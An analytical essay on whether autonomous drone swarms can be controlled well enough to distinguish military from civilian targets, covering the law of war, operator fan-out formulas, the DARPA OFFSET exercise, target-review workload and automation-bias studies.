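# Can autonomous drone swarms be controlled well enough to tell military from civilian targets?

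## What is a drone swarm, and what must an attacker distinguish?

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that exchange information and adjust to one another to pursue a shared task. The vehicles can be aircraft, boats, submarines or ground robots, but most public debate concerns small armed aircraft. Armed forces want swarms because many cheap machines can search a large area, continue after losses and overwhelm defences that would stop a few expensive ones. Critics argue that nobody can oversee hundreds of armed machines at once, and that without oversight the machines will strike people and buildings that the law of war protects.

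The dispute involves swarming and autonomy, which people often confuse. A weapon belongs to a swarm if it coordinates with other weapons. It is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. Many weapons have only one of these properties.

### What counts as a swarm

Zachary Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) defines a swarm as several unmanned platforms that share an objective and change their behaviour in response to messages from one another. He uses "drones en masse" for drones that do not communicate this way and are instead coordinated by people, either live or through prior programming. His example is a January 2018 attack on two Russian bases in Syria by 13 bomb-carrying drones made of plywood and tape. Maaike Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) makes the same distinction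 and suggests the name "proto-swarm" for an attack without internal coordination. She adds that the operator steers a swarm, or part of it, as a unit rather than controlling each drone separately.

Drone light shows are not swarms by Kallenborn's definition but drones en masse, because designers compute each drone's path before take-off. Yet in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he cited Intel's displays, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, as a sign of how easily swarms scale. The displays show that one company can launch and track about 2,000 drones in friendly airspace, but not that so many drones could divide targets among themselves while an enemy jams their radios. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a March 2026 Economist article in The Straits Times, reports that the Ukrainian firm Swarmer had tested swarms of no more than 25 drones,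 and that some analysts in Ukraine thought mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away.

Some weapons are hard to classify as swarms. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, can be fired in a salvo in which each missile attacks a different target, in order of priority. Engineers call this deconfliction, a rule that keeps several weapons from attacking the same target. The Russian V2U drone works in a similar way. The colour of each drone's wings marks its place in the order of attack, and a drone takes over if its camera shows that the one ahead has missed. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go out of turn, taking those behind it along. V2U drones react to one another, so they arguably form a very simple swarm. But they coordinate only the order of attack, so arguments about swarms that search, share their findings and reassign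 tasks do not apply to them.

Verbruggen distinguishes four ways in which swarms coordinate. Under central control, one leader commands every drone, while under hierarchical control the leader's orders pass down through layers. The other two have no leader. The drones may reach a consensus, for instance by voting or auctioning tasks, or coordination may emerge from each drone's reactions to its neighbours, as in a flock of starlings. Many roboticists reserve the word "swarm" for these leaderless types. Central planning finds acceptable solutions quickly and makes behaviour easier to plan, but orders spread slowly and losing the leader can cripple the group. A leaderless swarm does not depend on any one drone, needs little bandwidth and is easy to enlarge. It also survives jamming best, which is much of its appeal to armies. However, its members act on local information and the full picture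 is not available in any one place, so its behaviour is the hardest for a commander to predict.

### Who chooses the target

None of this settles who decides to attack. Human involvement in that decision comes in several degrees:

- Remote piloting: a person flies the drone, usually through its camera, and carries out the attack.
- Terminal guidance, also known as last-mile autonomy: a person chooses the target, and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight.
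- Human in the loop: the system may search for targets and propose them, but a person must approve each attack.
- Human on the loop: the system attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it.
- Autonomous selection without supervision: the system chooses and attacks targets after activation, and nobody need be watching.

Only the last two are autonomous weapons. A supervised system counts as one because it can strike without any human act, and its supervisor can only stop an attack that is already under way. The US Department of Defense's definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat as the standard one in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also explicitly covers weapons that an operator can override. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition is too broad for most purposes, since it includes missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines. But a definition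 can also be too narrow. The British Ministry of Defence once limited "autonomous" to systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

In practice, it is difficult to draw the line between terminal guidance and autonomous selection. In September 2026, a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers any system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair then explained that the people planning an attack choose the target if they pick out a particular formation themselves. If they name only a category and the system determines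 which objects within it to attack, the chair considers theتselection to be the system's. On that reading, a commander who marks five trucks in a column and lets software assign a drone to each is using a swarm without autonomous selection, but one who sends the same drones against "armoured vehicles in this valley" is using autonomous selection.

In several of the swarming products that The Straits Times described, a human still chooses the targets. Drones with Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, fly to a predefined area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until someone instructs them to strike targets that the operator has identified. With Nemyx, software from the American firm Auterion, the operator selects a target and the drones do the rest, including replacing a lost drone with another. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, is aiming for vast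 numbers of drones that find targets on their own. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military software often does not transfer to another type. For example, an objection to machines that choose their own targets does not apply to Pasika, but an objection to unpredictable coordination may apply.

### What the law requires

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government delegates at the CCW talks, says in effect that the law of war binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. Whoever sends a swarm therefore remains answerable for what it hits.

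The main rules on whom and what an attacker may strike are in *Protocol 1 Additional to the Geneva Conventions* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. But in 1996 the International Court of Justice counted the distinction between civilians and combatants among the cardinal principles of humanitarian law, which all states must observe whether or not they have joined the treaties.

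Under the duty of distinction in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

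Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An attacker who doubts whether a house, school or other normally civilian object is being used for military action must presume that it is not. Article 50 similarly requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt.

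An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. This is the rule of proportionality, and there is no agreed scale for weighing the harm against the advantage. Software that recognised every tank would still not show whether civilians were nearby. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to choose weapons and methods with a view to minimising civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, which is difficult with a weapon they cannot call back.

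Whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on their conduct and condition as well as their uniform. Article 41 protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are incapacitated by wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

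Legal status can therefore change while appearance stays the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army borrows a civilian bus to move its personnel, which makes the bus a military objective by use. Before the strike arrives, the bus goes back to carrying only civilians, but its shape, colour and engine heat have not changed. Conduct raises the same difficulty with people. Kallenborn's example is a man with a rifle, who may be a farmer. In a guerrilla war the farmer may also be a fighter, and correctly identifying the rifle does not show whether he is one. The ICRC contrasts the bus with military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Correctly identifying one of these largely establishes that it is a lawful target, though the surroundings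 still matter.

Lawyers disagree about what verification requires of a machine. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, splits the duty into four tasks in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026): gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, determine the target's legal status, and confirm that the object about to be struck is that target. The final task always concerns one particular object. The rule that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not help an attacker who cannot tell whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. A person who picks the target can complete all four tasks before launch. When the weapon picks the target, people can set the legal category, the target profile and the required level of confidence in advance, but the machine has to do the rest in flight. Israel's Harpy,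 an autonomous weapon that does not need a swarm, already works this way. It circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a stored library, dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

According to Sari, the ICRC holds that only humans may determine whether a strike is lawful. Users would then have to be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful. The ICRC proposes tight limits on target types, area and duration to make this realistic. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target before it has been found. He argues that the ICRC's principle, taken strictly, would outlaw every autonomous weapon, which the ICRC does not propose. His point about timing is hard to dispute, but it also means that any software doing part of the verification has to be good enough to do it. Sari accepts the widely held view that current systems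 cannot make the judgements proportionality requires. Without a person to make those judgements, a weapon would have to break off whenever it might harm civilians or civilian objects, which would significantly reduce its military usefulness.

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the older general rules still apply. The CCW's review conference in November 2026 launched two more years of work without a mandate for a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts' text from September also lost its references to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

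### The case that swarms cannot distinguish

Kallenborn argues that one class of swarm fails that measure: the armed, fully autonomous kind, whose members both move and choose targets by themselves. (He also wants states to treat such swarms as weapons of mass destruction.)

Kallenborn argues that swarms become harder for people to control as they grow. Swarms work by overwhelming an enemy, so armies have every reason to keep adding drones. Each additional drone has to avoid the others, fit into the plan and send back sensor data that somebody must absorb. Even operators who only decide whether to fire would have to follow many sensors in a remote place and watch every armed drone. Extra operators would cancel the savings that make swarms attractive, and a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands could not have one operator per attack drone. An enemy could also disable the swarm by killing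 the operator or cutting the radio link. Kallenborn expects these pressures to push armies towards autonomous targeting, and thinks that human control over a truly massive swarm may be impossible. As a sign of the strain on operators, he cites a 2017 RAND study in which about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in a focus group showed signs of burnout. That is evidence of hard working conditions in ordinary drone units, but it does not show how large a swarm people can control.

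A swarm that chooses its own targets has to recognise what it may attack. Its software must tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow, or when someone has disguised the object. It must also tell a soldier from an armed farmer, and an able soldier from a sick or injured one. In his Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn concludes that reliable discrimination may require near-human artificial intelligence, which he thought unlikely in the near future, if ever. He expects the task to be easier on the open ocean, though still a major challenge, because no branches or buildings hide a ship, and warships differ from civilian vessels in design and carry large, visible weapons.

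The article describes such swarms as "inherently unable to distinguish between military and civilian targets". The longer study is more qualified. In it, Kallenborn writes that autonomous swarms will be indiscriminate in the near term, but that later technology may change this. He sees no moral difference between a swarm whose targets people choose and any other long-range munition. He also accepts that the danger to civilians depends on where a weapon is used. South Korea's SGR-A1, a gun turret that can select targets by itself, endangers few civilians because it is fixed in place in the demilitarised zone, whereas a version on wheels could leave the zone. Under Article 51(4), however, a weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects. A swarm that can find warships on an empty sea but could not be trusted in a town does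 not obviously fit that description, although using it in the town would be unlawful. If Kallenborn's premises all hold, they support a conclusion only about certain uses of certain software, and his assessment of that software dates from 2020.

The argument that large numbers of drones need autonomy is also open to doubt, because it assumes that the operator's workload grows with the number of drones. A person has one target to approve if ten drones attack the same tank, but ten if they attack ten vehicles in different places.

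Defenders of swarms answer that a supervisor can give the group its task, area and targets, and leave routes and spacing to software. They add that recognition software doesn't need to understand farmers if its users send it only against radars or warships, in places with few civilians. Some defenders, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, also argue that machines could one day distinguish better than frightened soldiers do. The argument about radars and warships is persuasive, but only for such targets and places. It does not justify using a swarm to hunt infantry in villages, where armies also fight.

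Three separate questions remain. Can people control the swarm, meaning follow it, check the targets it proposes, foresee what it will do and stop it in time? Can software classify what its sensors pick up in the places where armies would actually use it? And do errors stay contained, or does an object that one drone mistakes for a tank become a target for all the others? Classification is already a problem for a single autonomous drone. Containing errors becomes a problem in a swarm because the drones share information, so even with an attentive operator and good software, a rare mistake can reach every drone before anyone has looked at it.

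## How many drones can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. It depends on how often each robot needs attention and for how long. Figures from experiments range from one to about a hundred, largely because the participants had very different jobs.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below a chosen minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. (They preferred to call the second quantity "interaction effort", because much of it is thinking, which is hard to time.)

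A robot that needs IT seconds of attention in every NT + IT seconds takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time. If all the robots are alike, the number that fills the person's time completely is one divided by that fraction:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can run alone for 120 seconds and the operator takes 10 seconds to help it. After helping the first drone, the operator has 120 seconds before that drone needs help again, which is enough time to help 12 others. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can supervise, is therefore 13.

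By the same formula, one person can look after 1,000 drones at 10 seconds each only if every drone can run alone for 9,990 seconds, or about 2 hours 46 minutes, while the operator deals with the other 999. Many small drones cannot stay in the air that long. If their batteries last 20 minutes, the operator has time for 120 interventions per flight, so at least 880 of the 1,000 drones will land without any individual attention. This supports Kallenborn's view that very large swarms push armies towards autonomy, at least where the operator deals with drones one by one.

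Engineers can raise fan-out by making robots more capable, which lengthens neglect time, or by improving the controls, which shortens interaction time. But a longer neglect time doesn't always mean a better robot, because, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, a slower robot also takes longer to get into trouble. Neglect time also depends on the minimum standard of performance chosen. A drone may search a valley efficiently for an hour with no help, yet need a person's judgement as soon as it finds something that might be a target. Its neglect time is an hour if the standard concerns flying and searching, but could be a few seconds if it concerns lawful attacks.

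### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but it tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into four steps: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the command. With more robots, choosing takes longer, and understanding the situation becomes harder because the operator has to remember or rediscover what each robot was doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought this switching of attention was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018), a survey of earlier research, reports that people can need up to seven seconds to recover from an interruption. Adding seven seconds to each intervention in the example above would cut fan-out from 13 to eight.

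Neglect time is also hard to measure. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, first estimated it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they made progress. These times were much longer than users allowed. Users redirected a robot early if they saw it heading for a dead end, and they often gave it short tasks because they did not trust it to handle small problems. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time. This gives the same answer as the original formula if the robot keeps working throughout each intervention.

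A further omission is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula's denominator:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Some waiting comes from queues, since a person can solve only one complex problem at a time. The rest comes from lost situation awareness, when the operator has not noticed that a drone needs help. That delay can last from seconds to minutes. In the example, an average wait of 10 seconds would reduce the number of drones one person can supervise from 13 to seven.

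Cummings and Mitchell tested this with a simulation in which operators supervised four aircraft sent to destroy air defences. Including waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because of lost awareness. They also tried management by exception, in which the automation proceeds by itself and the person steps in only when something is wrong. Predicted fan-out still fell by 36% because operators did not always notice problems, even though this approach should remove most of the queue. The result matters for weapons with a human on the loop, which rely on the supervisor noticing a mistaken attack. According to Cummings and Mitchell, even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can manage.

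The original formula also leaves the operator no spare time, because thirteen drones at 10 seconds each fill the whole 130-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance worsened significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would allow nine drones.

Averages also don't account for several drones needing help at the same time. If all 13 do, the last one waits two minutes. Swarms are especially prone to this because the formula is meant for independent robots, and drones that search together are likely to meet the same convoy or jamming at the same moment. Drones that need approval to attack might lose their targets while they wait, and drones with a human on the loop might attack before the supervisor gets to them.

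### A recent test with drone pilots

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used fan-out to plan an experiment on how well people cope around the predicted limit. Their system uses a headset to show the drones moving over a miniature three-dimensional model of a city. Pilots can supervise the whole fleet, change a drone's route or fly one drone by hand. From trials with three users, Xu and colleagues estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds and that an average intervention would take about 25 seconds. Using Olsen and Wood's version of the formula, they calculated a fan-out of 10.6.

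Six experienced pilots then supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones that were inspecting buildings. Three times in each seven-minute session, the experimenters paused the simulation, hid the display and asked about the state of the mission and the drones, for example how many drones had stopped and why. They scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
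|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet (approximate) | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Awareness of individual drones had already dropped sharply at 10, but the fleet's total output kept rising up to 15. A commander who looked only at output would have had good reason to add more drones. Accepting less awareness for more output may be sensible for building inspection, but it is more worrying for an armed swarm, where one drone can do serious harm while the mission as a whole is going well.

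The pilots had time to improve routes when they supervised five drones, but with 15 they mostly left the automation alone and reacted to alerts. One pilot said that 15 was a number for simulators only. Xu and colleagues regard 10.6 drones as an upper bound that holds only when the automation is reliable, and 5 to 10 as the practical range. The experiment used six pilots and no real aircraft, so it cannot establish that range precisely. It also did not include an enemy. Two of the pilots suggested letting the operator control drones in groups, which designers of larger swarms had already tried as a way to overcome the limit.

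### Commanding by plays

A play, or tactic, is a command that gives a group of drones a goal and leaves the details to software. For example, the operator might order a group to survey a building. Software then chooses suitable drones nearby, and each drone plans its own route. Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. In the university's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, she says that one person cannot drive every vehicle in such a swarm.

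With plays, the fan-out formula counts groups of drones instead of individual drones. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to give a group its task, and the group can then work alone for 120 seconds. The formula gives a fan-out of five groups. One person could then supervise 100 drones if each group had 20, or 1,000 if each had 200, without giving any more commands.

Hussein and colleagues describe experiments that support this reasoning. In two of them, people directed swarms of robots that searched for items and collected them, a standard task called foraging. In the first, people selected groups of robots or placed beacons to influence those nearby, and the number of instructions did not change significantly as the swarm grew. In the second, people steered the swarm through a few special members, such as a leader that the others followed, and their workload did not change significantly with swarm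 size. When people controlled aircraft manually, however, each additional aircraft raised their workload sharply.

With plays, it can even be better to leave a swarm alone for a while, because its members need time to settle after a command and a second command that comes too soon can disrupt them. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. The original fan-out formula doesn't account for this, because in that formula a robot's performance only gets worse while the operator is away.

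However, plays remove only the work that a whole group can share. If each drone needs one separate decision from a person every hour, and each decision takes 10 seconds, a swarm of 100 drones creates about 17 minutes of work an hour. A swarm of 1,000 creates 2 hours 47 minutes, enough to occupy nearly three people full-time. Whether plays can stop workload from growing with the number of drones therefore depends on how often individual drones need a decision. Routes and spacing seldom require one if the software works well, but possible targets in different places may each require one.

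### The OFFSET exercise of November 2021

The best-known field test of play-based command comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. OFFSET held six field exercises at army sites built to resemble towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

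The commander stood in a room without a view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the town. The team prepared a mission plan beforehand, in which the swarm typically surveyed the buildings, then looked for a high-value target and secured it. The commander started each part of the plan and issued further tactics as information came in. Many other team members kept the swarm working by looking after safety, changing batteries and running the software that passed commands to the vehicles.

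Only two people served as commanders. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what highly trained specialists could do, but provide little evidence of how an ordinary soldier would perform after a short course.

The vehicle counts include both physical and simulated vehicles. On the main days of data collection, the team had between 81 and 93 physical ground and air vehicles and added at least 30 simulated ones. On 16 November, for example, it prepared 91 physical vehicles, and the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander's total for the session reached 103. Oregon State University gives a figure of up to 250 vehicles at once over the whole project, but the largest swarm in the sessions that Adams and colleagues analysed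 had 190 vehicles, 50 of them simulated, and two commanders shared it.

To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Neural networks converted these signals into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. The researchers combined the estimates into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds and counted 60 or more as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores from 12 sessions, 377 showed overload, which is 3.1%, although the researchers report 3.2%.

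That percentage is less exact than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual effort with an average from an existing model, even though they expected vision to be one of the commander's main burdens. The neural networks came from an earlier experiment in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. The noise meter repeatedly failed, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values from a plausible range. Rain moved the first day's sessions to a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only simulated vehicles, and those sessions supplied about 16% of the usable scores. However, the commanders' own workload ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with about 47 for the sensor-based estimates, so they did not feel more burdened than the estimates indicated.

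A low average can also hide short periods of poor control. During a 35-minute demonstration for visitors on 16 November, 16% of the scores showed overload. The commander had launched many vehicles at once, some had blocked one another, and others had dropped out after simulated enemy action. The longest overload of the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds the next day, while the commander was trying to issue commands through a failing system. In an attack, many drones could strike in that time.

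One commander described two occasions when plays stopped helping. The commander felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles and each had to be selected by hand. At one point the software might have launched real drones when only simulated ones were supposed to fly, which could have endangered the safety crew. On another occasion the position data were at least half a minute old, and the commander recalled, "We were flying blind." Both times, the commander lost the benefit of working with groups just as the situation became more dangerous.

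OFFSET did not test whether a swarm can distinguish civilians from fighters, because both were marked with machine-readable labels. DARPA used AprilTags, printed square patterns similar to QR codes, to represent hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosives and high-value targets. A drone's camera read the pattern, and the software looked up what it meant. To "neutralise" a hostile fighter, a vehicle made a Bluetooth connection with the marker. Using tags was reasonable for DARPA's purpose, which was to let the teams concentrate on operating large numbers of drones.

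Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software would make more mistakes and might increase the commander's workload. Live video could help a person check what a drone had found, but the researchers expected even a few feeds to add work. In earlier OFFSET exercises, video feeds were of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings there was no connection at all. The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can direct about 100 machines through a town, but not that the same person could have looked at each target before an attack.

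### When a swarm gains or loses drones

Swarms change size during a mission as drones crash, run out of power or receive other tasks. During one long overload on 16 November, the OFFSET commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes in a much simpler setting.

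In one study, 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. A first group of 16 watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. A second group of 18 watched swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16.

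Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy, but their direction affected how hard the task felt. After a small increase, people generally reported a workload equal to or lower than that of people who had already been watching a swarm of the new size. After a small decrease, they reported an equal or higher workload. Hunt and colleagues think that gradual growth helps people adjust, while some of the strain of a larger swarm persists after it shrinks. If so, a commander whose swarm is slowly losing drones may not feel the expected drop in workload.

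Larger changes had a different effect. People were less accurate when the swarm grew by eight drones than when its size stayed the same, and more accurate when it shrank by eight. The differences in workload faded, which Hunt and colleagues interpret as a kind of mental reset. This suggests that sending a busy operator many more drones at once could make mistakes more likely just after the drones arrive.

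The experiment was small, and its participants watched short clips without giving any commands. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring of this kind, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The findings therefore justify testing changes in swarm size in realistic missions, but they do not establish 24 drones, or any other number, as a limit.

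### What "supervise" means

Chinese state television has claimed that one soldier can control 200 drones. The broadcaster has an interest in making China's weapons look impressive, but the number is not absurd. If the soldier attended to each drone in turn for 10 seconds, each would have to run alone for about 33 minutes between interventions. If the soldier commanded ten groups of 20, the task would resemble that of the OFFSET commanders. It is unclear from the number whether the soldier launches the drones, assigns them an area, chooses their targets or approves each attack.

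The same question applies to the research, because the people in each experiment were doing different things:

| Source | Machines per person | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 4, simulated | Monitored aircraft with targets assigned before launch, changed their plans and sometimes fired their weapons |
| Adams and colleagues | About 100, some simulated | Started parts of a prepared plan and gave tactics to groups |
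| Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24, simulated | Watched for a missing drone |
| Xu and colleagues | 5 to 15, simulated | Launched and rerouted inspection drones and helped those in trouble |

These numbers measure different abilities, not one human limit. A commander can direct 100 drones and still be unable to say what any particular one is doing, as the fall in awareness among Xu's pilots suggests. None of the experiments required participants to decide whether an unfamiliar vehicle or person was a lawful target.

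If a swarm proposes 30 targets in ten minutes, its supervisor has 20 seconds to decide on each one and no time for anything else, whether the swarm has 30 drones or 300. Plays cannot reduce this work unless one decision can properly cover several targets. How large a swarm one person can supervise in the legal sense therefore depends on how long a proper check takes, and on whether a hurried supervisor would do that check or just accept what the software suggests.

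## Can people check the targets a swarm proposes?

If a person must approve every attack, a swarm needs enough reviewers to keep up with the targets it proposes. Their number follows from four quantities:

reviewers needed = drones × proposals per drone per minute × minutes per review ÷ share of time each reviewer can be busy

If each of 1,000 drones proposes a target every ten minutes, the swarm makes 100 proposals a minute. If each review takes 20 seconds, keeping up requires 34 people working without pause, or 48 people working within the 70% workload limit. If each review takes two minutes, it requires 200 people without pause, or 286 within the limit.

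Even 48 people could fall behind, because proposals will not arrive evenly. They can review at most 144 proposals a minute. If the swarm passes over a convoy and makes 300 proposals in one minute, the last of them will wait for more than a minute.

A large number of targets does not by itself make human review impossible. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day, a pace that US Central Command claimed to have exceeded in the war with Iran. But 179 people, each working one eight-hour shift a day and reviewing targets for 70% of it, could spend an hour on each target. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, warns of rubber-stamping in Ukraine, where software called Avengers can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera video. That is about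 71 an hour, so if they arrived evenly, four people on duty at all times could spend two minutes on each.

An army can study a bridge for days before bombing it, but when a drone in a swarm finds a truck, reviewers may have to decide before the truck drives away. Armies also adopt targeting software partly to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched a targeting cell from the Iraq War that had needed more than 2,000. An army that wants such savings may be reluctant to hire hundreds of reviewers.

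### Sending people fewer proposals

Designers can reduce reviewers' work by merging reports of the same object or discarding the weakest reports. The table shows both methods applied to the swarm of 1,000 drones, with reviewers busy 70% of the time.

| What reviewers receive | Decisions per minute | Reviewers at 20 seconds each | Reviewers at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposal | 100 | 48 | 286 |
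| Half of the proposals, after filtering | 50 | 24 | 143 |
| One report for every five proposals, after merging | 20 | 10 | 58 |
| Merged reports, with half then filtered out | 10 | 5 | 29 |

Merging similar reports usually loses the least information. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) simulated one to five drones searching for fires, vehicle collisions and oil spills. Each mission had a single incident, but the drones reported a median of 37 pictures. At 20 seconds each, an operator would need 12 minutes 20 seconds to check them, nearly twice as long as a typical flight with three drones. Many pictures overlapped, because the software examined one every 16 metres and each covered about 170 metres of ground. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest merging neighbouring pictures into one report. In an armed swarm, however, this could also combine two nearby objects, such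 as an armoured vehicle and an ambulance stopped beside it.

A stricter filter carries a different risk, because it would remove some real reports as well as some false ones. The median share of reported pictures that showed the incident ranged from 57% to 95%, depending on the type of incident. In 6 of the 11 missions that failed, a drone flew over the incident but its software did not report it. Civilians would not be harmed by a missed military target, but they could die if the filter hides evidence against an attack, such as an earlier picture of children boarding the truck. Filtering also doesn't catch errors that the software scores with high confidence. If it scores a civilian bus as almost certainly a troop carrier, the bus goes to the top of the queue.

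In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) raises a related concern about swarms in disaster response. Operators see data that software has already filtered, combined and scored, so the people who design the display influence what operators can notice.

A commander could also ask for one approval per group of vehicles. This saves time only if reviewers treat the group as a single object. Someone who spends 20 seconds on a column of ten vehicles has two seconds for each, and may overlook a bus in the middle. The Cipher Brief recommends capping the number of priority alerts each person receives. A cap protects civilians only if the drones don't fire at anything nobody has reviewed.

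### What an approval is worth

Forty-eight reviewers offer little protection if they approve whatever the software proposes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject reliable advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice about military aircraft. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether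 they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those who knew most. People who know a little about AI may therefore rely on it more than people who know nothing about it. But changing an answer could be the right choice, since the advice was often right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

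In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, and the researchers' statistical model estimates 8.3% and 18.2% for rounds with wrong advice only.

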